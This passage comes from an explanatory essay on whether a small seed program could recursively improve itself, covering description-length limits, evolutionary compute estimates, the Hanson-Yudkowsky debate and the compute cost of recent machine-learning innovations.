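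Description length does limit one ability, which is deciding whether programs ever stop. If a solver could decide this for every program of up to N bits, another program could use it to run only those that stop, collect their outputs and print the first string that is missing. No program of N bits or fewer prints that string, so this one must be longer than N bits. The rest of it is short, so the solver must have close to N bits. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks it is too remote to matter. A program of 400 bits might simulate a universe in which a civilisation develops science over trillions of years, and all that civilisation's knowledge would still have a description length of about 400 bits. Such a program would need far more computation than any real seed could get, but algorithms like sorting are far from the limit.

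### An argument from prediction

The Twitter user @atroyn later tried to connect description length directly to intelligence, defined as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. @atroyn argued that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must itself be more complex. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to output a program more complex than itself, which @atroyn took to be impossible.

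*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a program can predict better without being more complex. An ideal reasoner may need only a short program for its starting assumptions and how to update them. A flawed reasoner can take much longer to describe, because the description must also specify its mistakes. A better program may therefore be shorter than the one it replaces.

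One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program might store a hundred measurements of the ball's path and draw straight lines between them. Another might use a parabola, calculated from the starting position, the starting velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each measurement is a time and a height, and every number takes 32 bits, the table needs 6,400 bits. The parabola needs three numbers, or 96 bits, plus a short formula, and it predicts better.

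Other commenters look for a version of the argument that works. Suppose the first program is already the shortest one that predicts with a given accuracy. Any program that predicts more accurately must then be at least as long, and if it is much longer, the first program cannot output it. This is correct, but people are unlikely to write a seed that is the shortest possible program at its level. Even if they did, the seed could still become faster, which description length does not measure. Another commenter points out that a program must be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. This limits a closed predictor only if it must handle every such sequence, including those that never occur in practice.

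### How a closed program could tell that it has improved

Yampolskiy's survey lists many other possible limits on self-improvement. Some are physical, such as the speed of light and the energy computation uses, though he thinks present systems are probably very far from these. The more pressing limits concern judging whether a rewrite is an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour, such as being intelligent. A rewrite may improve a program's chess and weaken its poker, and someone has to decide which matters more. A program may also have no way to test for abilities above its own. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and may build up over many rewrites until they cause a failure.

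Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs. One can still run a particular program for a limited time and check its output, which was enough in the sorting example. The problem is harder when nobody has written an exact test.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if a model is trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training yields the same model again, while imperfect training yields a different one with nothing to ensure that it is better. If models from the same family also propose and judge the changes, a rising score may reflect only growing agreement among them.

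Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs a standard other than the system's current output. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or an exact specification can provide one, and both fit inside a closed seed. An isolated program could therefore keep getting better at proving theorems or finding faster code. It would have much more trouble with speech recognition, because a speech recogniser has to be tested against how people talk, which a program cannot work out from its own code.

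### What reading and experiments add

Mahoney's bound no longer applies once a program receives new information. A 125-kilobyte text file can add as many as a million bits, whereas a million rewrites without outside input add about 20. McCabe thought the whole issue moot because any real device receives a huge amount of complex input.

*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney reserved the term recursive self-improvement for processes that use no outside information beyond what was available at the start. This definition excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. Denis answered that a fully general search is not feasible, and that the way to speed it up is to add what he called context, meaning information about which problems really occur. He thought far fewer problems occur than mathematics allows.

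Zenil and colleagues point out that a machine could gather outside information with very little human involvement, by reading instruments, querying databases and running experiments. They also argue that the share of outside data can shrink towards zero without doing harm, provided that the total correction grows without limit. In their simplest model, each new version of a system mixes its predecessor with a fraction α of outside data, so each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 999 updates is a thousandth of its original size and keeps falling towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. This assumes that the outside data are right and that training reproduces the mixture exactly.

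No one knows how much a seed must contain before it can learn from the world. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney suggested a lower bound equal to the complexity of the hardware or programming language, plus some model of the environment, whose size he could not estimate. He was more hopeful about biology, where by his estimate about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits. Yampolskiy also treats the minimum size of a seed as an open question, and thinks brute force might find a seed if that minimum is very small.

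### The conjecture of an introspection threshold

In the 1940s, John von Neumann suspected that there is a critical size below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, and above which it can build machines that are equally or more complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar threshold for self-improvement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with a complete description of itself that it can read, run and change.

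Their formal model is a program that reconstructs its own source code, simulates that code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version, which then does the same. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such programs exist. Yampolskiy had worried that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room for the result. The program avoids part of this problem by storing a template and filling it in with a copy of the template, so it does not need an endless series of nested descriptions. A program that prints its own source code in this way can fit on one line of Python.

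The model assumes a finite, self-contained system in which the program has full access to its own code, the evaluator and the modifier always finish, and the simulation stops after a limited time. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can reach any source code in a finite number of rewrites. They also prove that any self-contained program able to direct a complete rewrite of itself must have this structure.

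Neither theorem guarantees that the rewrites will be improvements, since "any source code" includes useless programs. The number of rewrites can also be enormous. One of the proofs uses a modifier that goes through all strings in order of length, and it may need about 2¹⁰¹ steps to reach a particular 100-bit string. The threshold is not much of an obstacle to a small seed, which can easily contain its own description. The hard part is getting an evaluator that picks out better programs, and the model assumes one exists.

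Zhang and colleagues find no good evidence that current language models have passed the threshold. A model's weights are far too large for it to read at once, and nobody has shown that a deployed model can inspect and control them. But the conjecture applies only to systems that improve entirely by themselves. If an outside process varies programs and keeps the ones that work, the programs don't need descriptions of their own code.

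## What biological evolution and human culture suggest

Biological evolution is an outside process of this kind. It varies organisms and keeps those that reproduce, and it is the only search known to have reached general intelligence from a simple start. Its history gives some idea of what a small seed would face, although nobody can rerun it to check.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. A blind search that tried 10⁴⁰ programs could find one about 133 bits long, whereas the human genome has about six billion bits. Natural selection got much further than blind search would have because it rewards partial success. An eye that can only tell light from dark already helps its owner, and later changes can build on it, much as Schmidhuber's OOPS built on its frozen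 programs.

It is still surprising that evolution kept producing more complex organisms. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that every new structure adds more ways to vary a design, so the number of candidates grows as organisms become more complex. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, just as early discovery programs such as Eurisko stalled at a modest level. Hall infers that something in the way genes represent an organism keeps narrowing evolution's search as complexity grows. He thinks programmers could probably adapt this mechanism for software, but they would first have to identify it.

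### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution's search in one year. They counted only the work done by nervous systems, since engineers with electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵.

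The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model's level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per simulated second. The most detailed models need around ten billion, and models that treat groups of neurons as units may need only one per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied these figures by 10²⁵ neurons and a billion years, and reported that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to finish the simulation in a year. (The inputs they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end.) With the 1,000-FLOP model, the whole simulation takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

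Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a lower figure than Shulman and Bostrom with a similar method. Her report estimates the computation needed to train an AI that transforms the economy, and one of its reference points is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumes that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, for a combined rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the rate, which is 10²⁸ FLOP per second for Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons.

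AI developers have never trained anything on that scale. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's report, puts the computation used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10²³ FLOP, and the growth in training computation since then at 3.6-fold a year. Six years of such growth would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What the computation covers | FLOP |
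|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| A human brain from birth to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | about 10²⁴ |
| A large training run in 2026, if growth was 3.6-fold a year | about 2 × 10²⁶ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons, by Cotra's estimate | about 10⁴¹ |
| The same, by Shulman and Bostrom's method with simple neurons | about 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

The machine from the section on blind search, which does 10¹⁸ steps a second, would take about three quadrillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even if the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would not reach that total for about another 26 years.

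A designer could do much better than simply rerunning evolution. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence, and often works against bigger brains because they use more energy and delay maturity. Much of the selection acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as parasites' ability to infect hosts and hosts' immune defenses. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived. A designer could use smaller populations and tests less affected by luck.

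Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. This range is so wide that the total gives little guidance. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's figure leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the same machine would finish in a hundredth of a second. Taking off five leaves 10³⁶ FLOP, still billions of times more than any training run has used.

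Evolution tested animals in the real world, but a computer would have to simulate their surroundings as well as their brains. Neither estimate includes the extra computation. If intelligence could evolve only in a physically exact world, the simulation would require far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such exactness is necessary, because a simpler environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

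Results in machine learning suggest that engineers need far less computation than the evolutionary total, at least for some abilities. DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. At the rate Cotra estimated, animal brains did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If researchers searched no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra put the chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough for transformative AI, using 2020 methods, at about 90%. But AlphaStar, like AlphaZero, started with a learning method that people had designed, so the small amount of computation it used is weak evidence about how much a bare seed would need.

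### Why success on Earth may mislead

These totals cover only Earth, which may have been extraordinarily lucky. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live where it did, a bias called an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. If only one planet in a million succeeds, anyone relying on simulated evolution should expect to simulate about a million planets, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

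Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails, and one of these people learns that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Her chance of being in room 7 is 1 in 10 after heads and 1 in 1,000 after tails, so she should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

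Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that humans exist is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because if it does, far more planets have observers like them. In the example above, this favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no amount of biological evidence could outweigh. Some philosophers accept this, but others are suspicious of an argument that settles a biological question with almost no biology. If they rely on self-sampling alone, the existence of humans is not evidence either way, so they need evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

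Any observer's ancestors must have evolved intelligence, so human evolution alone is weak evidence of how likely that was. Octopuses and crows are better evidence because humans could have existed without those animals becoming intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, which split from the human line about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get food without any training. Going from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be very improbable on a planet like Earth.

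This does not rule out luck before or after that stretch. All these animals inherited their nervous system from a shared ancestor, and the first nervous system may have been extremely hard to produce. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche first. The brains of crows and octopuses might also work in a way that cannot be extended much further.

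Timing is another source of evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest 100 hours. Among the rare attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour. These times don't show how hard each of those locks was, but the time left at the end hints at how many hard locks there were.

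A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable. If intelligence needs n such steps in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, with 1.1 billion left, so humans appeared after four fifths of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred.

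Evolution therefore probably did not get lucky hundreds of times in a row, but the model does not rule out a few steps that were each almost impossible. Under the model, more than one hard step is very unlikely since the split from chimpanzees six million years ago, but the step to general intelligence could have been that one. The physicist Brandon Carter takes the late appearance of humans in Earth's life as evidence that intelligence is rare. He argues that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, observers should expect to appear earlier.

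### What the size of the genome shows

The result of evolution's search is compact, however much computation the search took. Human DNA has about three billion bases. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The language model with seven billion weights mentioned earlier is almost nineteen times that size. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, so the part that matters for the brain is smaller. Mahoney's figure of 10⁷ bits is little more than a megabyte.

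A description of under 800 megabytes is thus enough to grow a system that can learn language and mathematics. This is good evidence that a seed for general intelligence does not have to be enormous, but it doesn't come close to showing that a few hundred lines of code would be enough. Size alone is also a poor guide to ability, since mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same length, as Cotra notes.

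The figure leaves out the machinery needed to use the genome. A cell has to read the genome and build proteins from it, chemistry folds those proteins, and a mother's body supplies food and warmth. A seed on a computer would need substitutes for all of these. As in the sorting example, a description can be short largely because of the language in which it is written.

You also can't tell from a program's length how much computation it took to find. Cotra estimates that it took 10⁴¹ FLOP of brain activity for evolution to arrive at the human genome, and that a brain grown from that genome uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach its most productive age. The search therefore took 10¹⁷ times as much computation as the learning. If people found an equally good learning algorithm, a lack of computers would hardly keep them from training it, since training GPT-3 already took about a tenth of the computation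 of a human upbringing.

AI systems do not yet seem to learn as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra suspects that babies learn faster partly because evolution has given them a head start with faces, language and the behaviour of objects. If so, some of what looks like learning in babies is the result of evolution's earlier search.

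Cotra also considered whether researchers could match the genome's compactness. She imagined a model with 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Her median estimate for training it was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations, compared with one to a hundred in an ordinary neural network. She doubted that researchers could design such a model soon, because they would have to understand how genes build a brain or invent something equally effective.

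### Whether intelligence has a short core

Much of what adults know is not in the genome, and no one could discover it alone. They learn it from other people, who learned it the same way. A small seed might therefore need only a good learning algorithm, or it might need a civilisation's worth of knowledge before it could do anything impressive.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought the algorithm mattered most. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), one of his posts from the debate, he distinguishes the process that designs things from the things it designs. Natural selection is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction, yet it produced cats, which are vastly more complicated.

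Yudkowsky thinks that people overlook how much the brain contributes because it works unnoticed. A chimpanzee can't use the rules of science, such as testing ideas by experiment, even if someone explains them. Training in good reasoning can't turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, but some minor genetic differences apparently can. He also observes that roughly constant selection turned apes into humans without each advance taking exponentially longer.

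Yudkowsky argues that the process doing the designing has hardly ever improved itself so far. Cells, DNA and sex made natural selection work better, and writing and science did the same for human thought, but people still have the same brain structures as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky admits that this is reasoning by analogy and good only for qualitative predictions. He also says that a weak AI would make no progress, just like a chimpanzee told to redesign its brain, so his argument does not show that a seed below the necessary level could improve itself.

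Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart had the right idea at the right time about the most powerful invention of the century. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

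Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved the project. He thinks most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He sees no reason why a small group of AI minds could do without them if Engelbart could not. Elsewhere in the debate, he lists conditions under which one competitor can leave the others far behind, including little leakage of information to rivals and a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. A short core of intelligence would be such a product.

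Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thinks the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. A computer mouse does not change the brain of the person who designs the next one. Hanson answers that he can't see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools do. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that people use, but weaker evidence about a system that can alter the way it thinks.

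The AI researcher François Chollet went further than Hanson in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without these would achieve little, however good their brain. He concluded that a single brain cannot design one more intelligent than itself and that only a civilisation could, over a long time. He also thought that science already improves itself without exploding, because each field gets harder as it advances.

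Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example is a fair reply to part of Chollet's argument. Chimpanzees who live among people have books and tools around them and still don't become scientists, so the brain must supply something that the surroundings cannot. But Yudkowsky's own remark about the first farmers supports Chollet's view. They had the same brain structures as modern engineers and couldn't have built a computer, so a brain without accumulated knowledge is not enough. Together, the examples suggest that brains and culture both make an enormous difference.

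A seed that can read human texts gets much of the content from them and might need only the core. The core is harder to get, because nobody has written down the brain's learning algorithm. An isolated seed would have to rediscover the content as well, even if Yudkowsky is right about how powerful the core is.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the case for a short core in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He starts from an older scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. His version depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain, that researchers have not yet discovered. People use the same brain for farming, chess and quantum physics, and the last two played no part in its evolution, so it must contain some very general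 way of learning. Byrnes argues that a small group that understood this algorithm would not need a huge data centre or decades of further research.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers wheeled suitcases as an exception, but the comparison is weak because few people were trying to improve suitcases, while AI companies employ thousands of researchers to look for better learning methods.

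Cotra makes a related argument against the idea that a human lifetime's worth of computation is enough. Companies could already afford far more than that in 2020, so if it were enough, they would have trained a transformative model. This is evidence that it wasn't enough with the methods of the time or those within a few years' reach. The argument is weaker against Byrnes, since a company can't pay to run an algorithm that nobody knows.

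Progress since 2020 has followed neither side's picture exactly. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI has improved mainly through more computation, along with steady gains in algorithms that made each FLOP about three times as useful every year. Cotra had expected a gain of only about 30% a year. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought likely has not arrived. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many contributions, and language models also depend heavily on content that people wrote. But the code that trains them is short, and it works in much the same way whether they are learning about law, cookery or programming. The code may be a core that works only with a great deal of content to learn from.

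### Hall's argument that takeoff needs a community

Hall asks whether any learner can keep improving itself without limit, an ability he calls universality. He first gives reasons for doubt. Every known animal stops learning at some point, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. As of 2007, every program that improved itself had eventually stopped improving. Learning speed also trades off against generality, because a system learns quickly only if it favours certain kinds of answers, which makes it worse at finding others.

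Hall thinks the strongest evidence for universality is the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, takes in information slowly, grows old and dies. Science as a whole has none of these limits and no obvious ceiling. It also avoids the trade-off between speed and generality. One researcher with the wrong assumptions may be stuck for life, but thousands with different assumptions can try many approaches until one fits. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when most of his field rejected it.

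Hall suspects that the average person falls just short of universality. Only about one person in a hundred becomes a scientist or engineer, and he estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of around 140. He therefore concludes that self-improvement can compound without limit only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Any takeoff would then come more slowly than people imagine when they picture a single machine rewriting its code.

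The inference counts strongly against an isolated seed that starts with little ability. No one has ever rebuilt science alone, and the largest known stock of algorithms came from many people who checked and corrected one another. An isolated seed that gets stuck can get help from a colleague with different assumptions only if it creates one.

It is a weaker argument that the takeoff itself must be slow. A human research community takes decades to grow, because each member needs an upbringing and an education. Once developers have one research-level AI, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers each, which would have kept the community small. If many copies fit on the available hardware, a research community could form within days. He also calculated that ten years of hardware progress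 would make such an AI a thousand times faster, enough to produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

Later evidence also counts against Hall's forecast about jobs. He expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. By 2020, Cotra could already cite language models that helped people write routine code.

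A takeoff also doesn't need unlimited improvement. A system only has to go far beyond human research ability, and it could do that even if it hit a ceiling later. The scientific community is a single example of unbounded learning, so it shows that a community can be enough, but not that one is necessary. Hall allows that evolution, which has no researchers, may be another example.

Copying doesn't resolve one of Hall's concerns, because a thousand copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. They may behave more like one very productive scientist than a community. To get the benefit Hall describes, developers would need AIs that approach problems differently.

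## What it cost people to invent the algorithms in use

The research community that impressed Hall kept good records. Machine learning papers usually report the size of the model, the amount of training data and the chips used, so a reader can work out roughly how much computation an invention took. That gives a rough estimate of how much computation a small seed would need to find the same algorithms again, provided that it searches about as well as people do.

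### The experiments behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two open language models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total computation used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison.

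The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which eight researchers published in 2017. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. A modern AI chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, it could repeat all the experiments in about 28 hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers pay between $1.50 and $3 an hour for such a chip, so the experiments would now cost between $42 and $84.

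Many of the other entries also took little computation. Half of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP each, about a month on one chip. Barnett finds that about half would fit within the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Nine took almost no computation. Most of these nine are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, such as dividing a model among many chips. The trained model comes out the same, so researchers need only a short test to see whether the method saves time or memory, though that test may still require a lot of hardware. Researchers who developed one method for splitting up very large models had the equivalent of nearly 500 modern chips. A seed on one chip could not test that method, but it would not need it either.

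The computation used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among the 27 innovations that needed substantial computation. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so spending on a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop in 2028. Computation may have grown because good ideas are getting harder to find. It may also have grown because researchers with more chips run larger experiments, which Barnett thinks explains at least part of the growth.

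### What the papers leave out

Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the computation that researchers used. The innovations might have required less than these totals, because researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

The totals leave out most of the earlier work that each innovation builds on. The 28 hours for the Transformer don't include the time spent developing two methods it relied on: byte-pair encoding, a 2015 method for splitting text into common fragments, and layer normalisation, a 2016 method that keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range.

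They also leave out much of the testing at larger scale. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one, and the experiments that check this often appear in other papers. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, is one of the few cases where Barnett's list includes both the original experiments and the later tests. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2022, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to confirm the method two years later.

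Thinking was probably a larger omission for the Transformer. Cotra's estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for the first 32 years of a human brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, the eight authors' brains together did as much computation in an hour and a half as all their published experiments. They needed so few experiments because they had a good idea of what to try. A seed that cannot reason about neural networks has to run many more trials.

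Failed experiments are the hardest to count, because researchers seldom publish them, but companies' spending gives some indication. Denain and Wu, who work with the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024 went on final training runs, which produce the released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, over periods running into 2025. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Total spending on research computation was therefore about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

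These ratios are only a proxy for the failure rate. A final training run is not the same as a published experiment, and much of the other spending did not go on failures. For OpenAI, Epoch AI excluded the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run from the cost of the final run, although many of them presumably succeed. The ratios also compare dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to lose more chip time to crashed jobs and idle periods than final runs do, so the ratios in FLOP are probably lower.

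### Adding up the bill

Barnett's figures for the 27 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A few recent papers account for most of this, with eleven entries making up 98%. The other 25 innovations, including the Transformer and the nine that took almost no computation, add up to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or a little over two years of computing on one chip.

The table multiplies the total by several factors to allow for unpublished work. It again assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

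| Allowance for unpublished work | FLOP | Time on one chip | Time on 10,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 118 years | 4 days | $1.6–3.1 million |
| 4.4 times (MiniMax's ratio) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 520 years | 19 days | $7–14 million |
| 10.4 times (OpenAI's ratio) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 years | 45 days | $16–32 million |
| 100 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 12,000 years | 14 months | $160–310 million |
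| 1,000 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 118,000 years | 12 years | $1.6–3.1 billion |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computation for research, excluding final training runs. At the same rental prices, with chips running at 15% of their peak speed, that would buy around 10²⁷ FLOP, about 700 times Barnett's total. Much of that computation must have gone to work unrelated to these 36 innovations, but many other organisations were also looking for improvements.

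Paper counts also suggest how much research there was for every idea that ended up in these two models. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found 66,175 AI publications from leading companies between 2010 and mid-2023, about 1,800 for each of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. The comparison is loose, since most of those papers had other aims and universities produced seven of the innovations.

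A large company could afford even the computation in the last row. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026, and the rent in that row is 3% to 6% of that. A small isolated seed on one chip could not do the computation in any row, unless it searched far more efficiently than people did.

A seed that can read should get these innovations with much less work, since the papers describe them. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier benefit similarly. They can read publications, hear rumours, train on the output of better models or learn that something is possible, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax used more than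 three quarters of its research computation on something other than final runs. Reading about a method evidently doesn't remove the need to experiment, at least for companies trying to build competitive models.

### The price of trying changes blindly

All these sums assume people's skill in choosing what to test. Levin's universal search works without that skill, and its running time depends heavily on how long each test takes. Testing a learning algorithm means training a model, which takes far longer than the tiny fraction of a second needed to test a sorting program.

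Suppose a seed already has working code for a language model and can describe changes to it so compactly that the improvement it needs takes only 20 bits. There are about a million changes of that length. If each test takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 40 minutes on one chip, trying them all takes 10²⁴ FLOP. For a single innovation, that is over 80 years on one chip and about 70% of Barnett's total. If the improvement takes 30 bits, trying every change of that length takes 10²⁷ FLOP.

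The seed could save computation by training smaller models in its tests. To try a million changes in a year on one chip, it would have to limit each test to about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Tests that small probably can't identify the best algorithms, because some algorithms show most of their advantage only in large models.

### Improvements that small tests miss

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 had reduced the computation needed to train a language model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same prediction error.

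Most of the changes saved less than half of the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, because the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three things they had not tested:

- networks that use only some of their parts for each word (a factor of 2)
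- better training data (a factor of about 3)
- better ways of splitting up text (a factor of about 1.6)

At this small scale, the gains from known innovations multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues think that much of the missing gain appears only with more computation. They compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29 times as efficient at around 3 × 10¹⁶. In their fitted curves, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the training computation. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39,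 or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its computation.

The other innovation that depends on scale is a better way to divide computation between a larger network and more text. In an influential paper, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the later advice. The gain falls from about 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to only about 1% at 10¹⁹, which a noisy test would hardly detect, then rises to about 3.4-fold at 10²².

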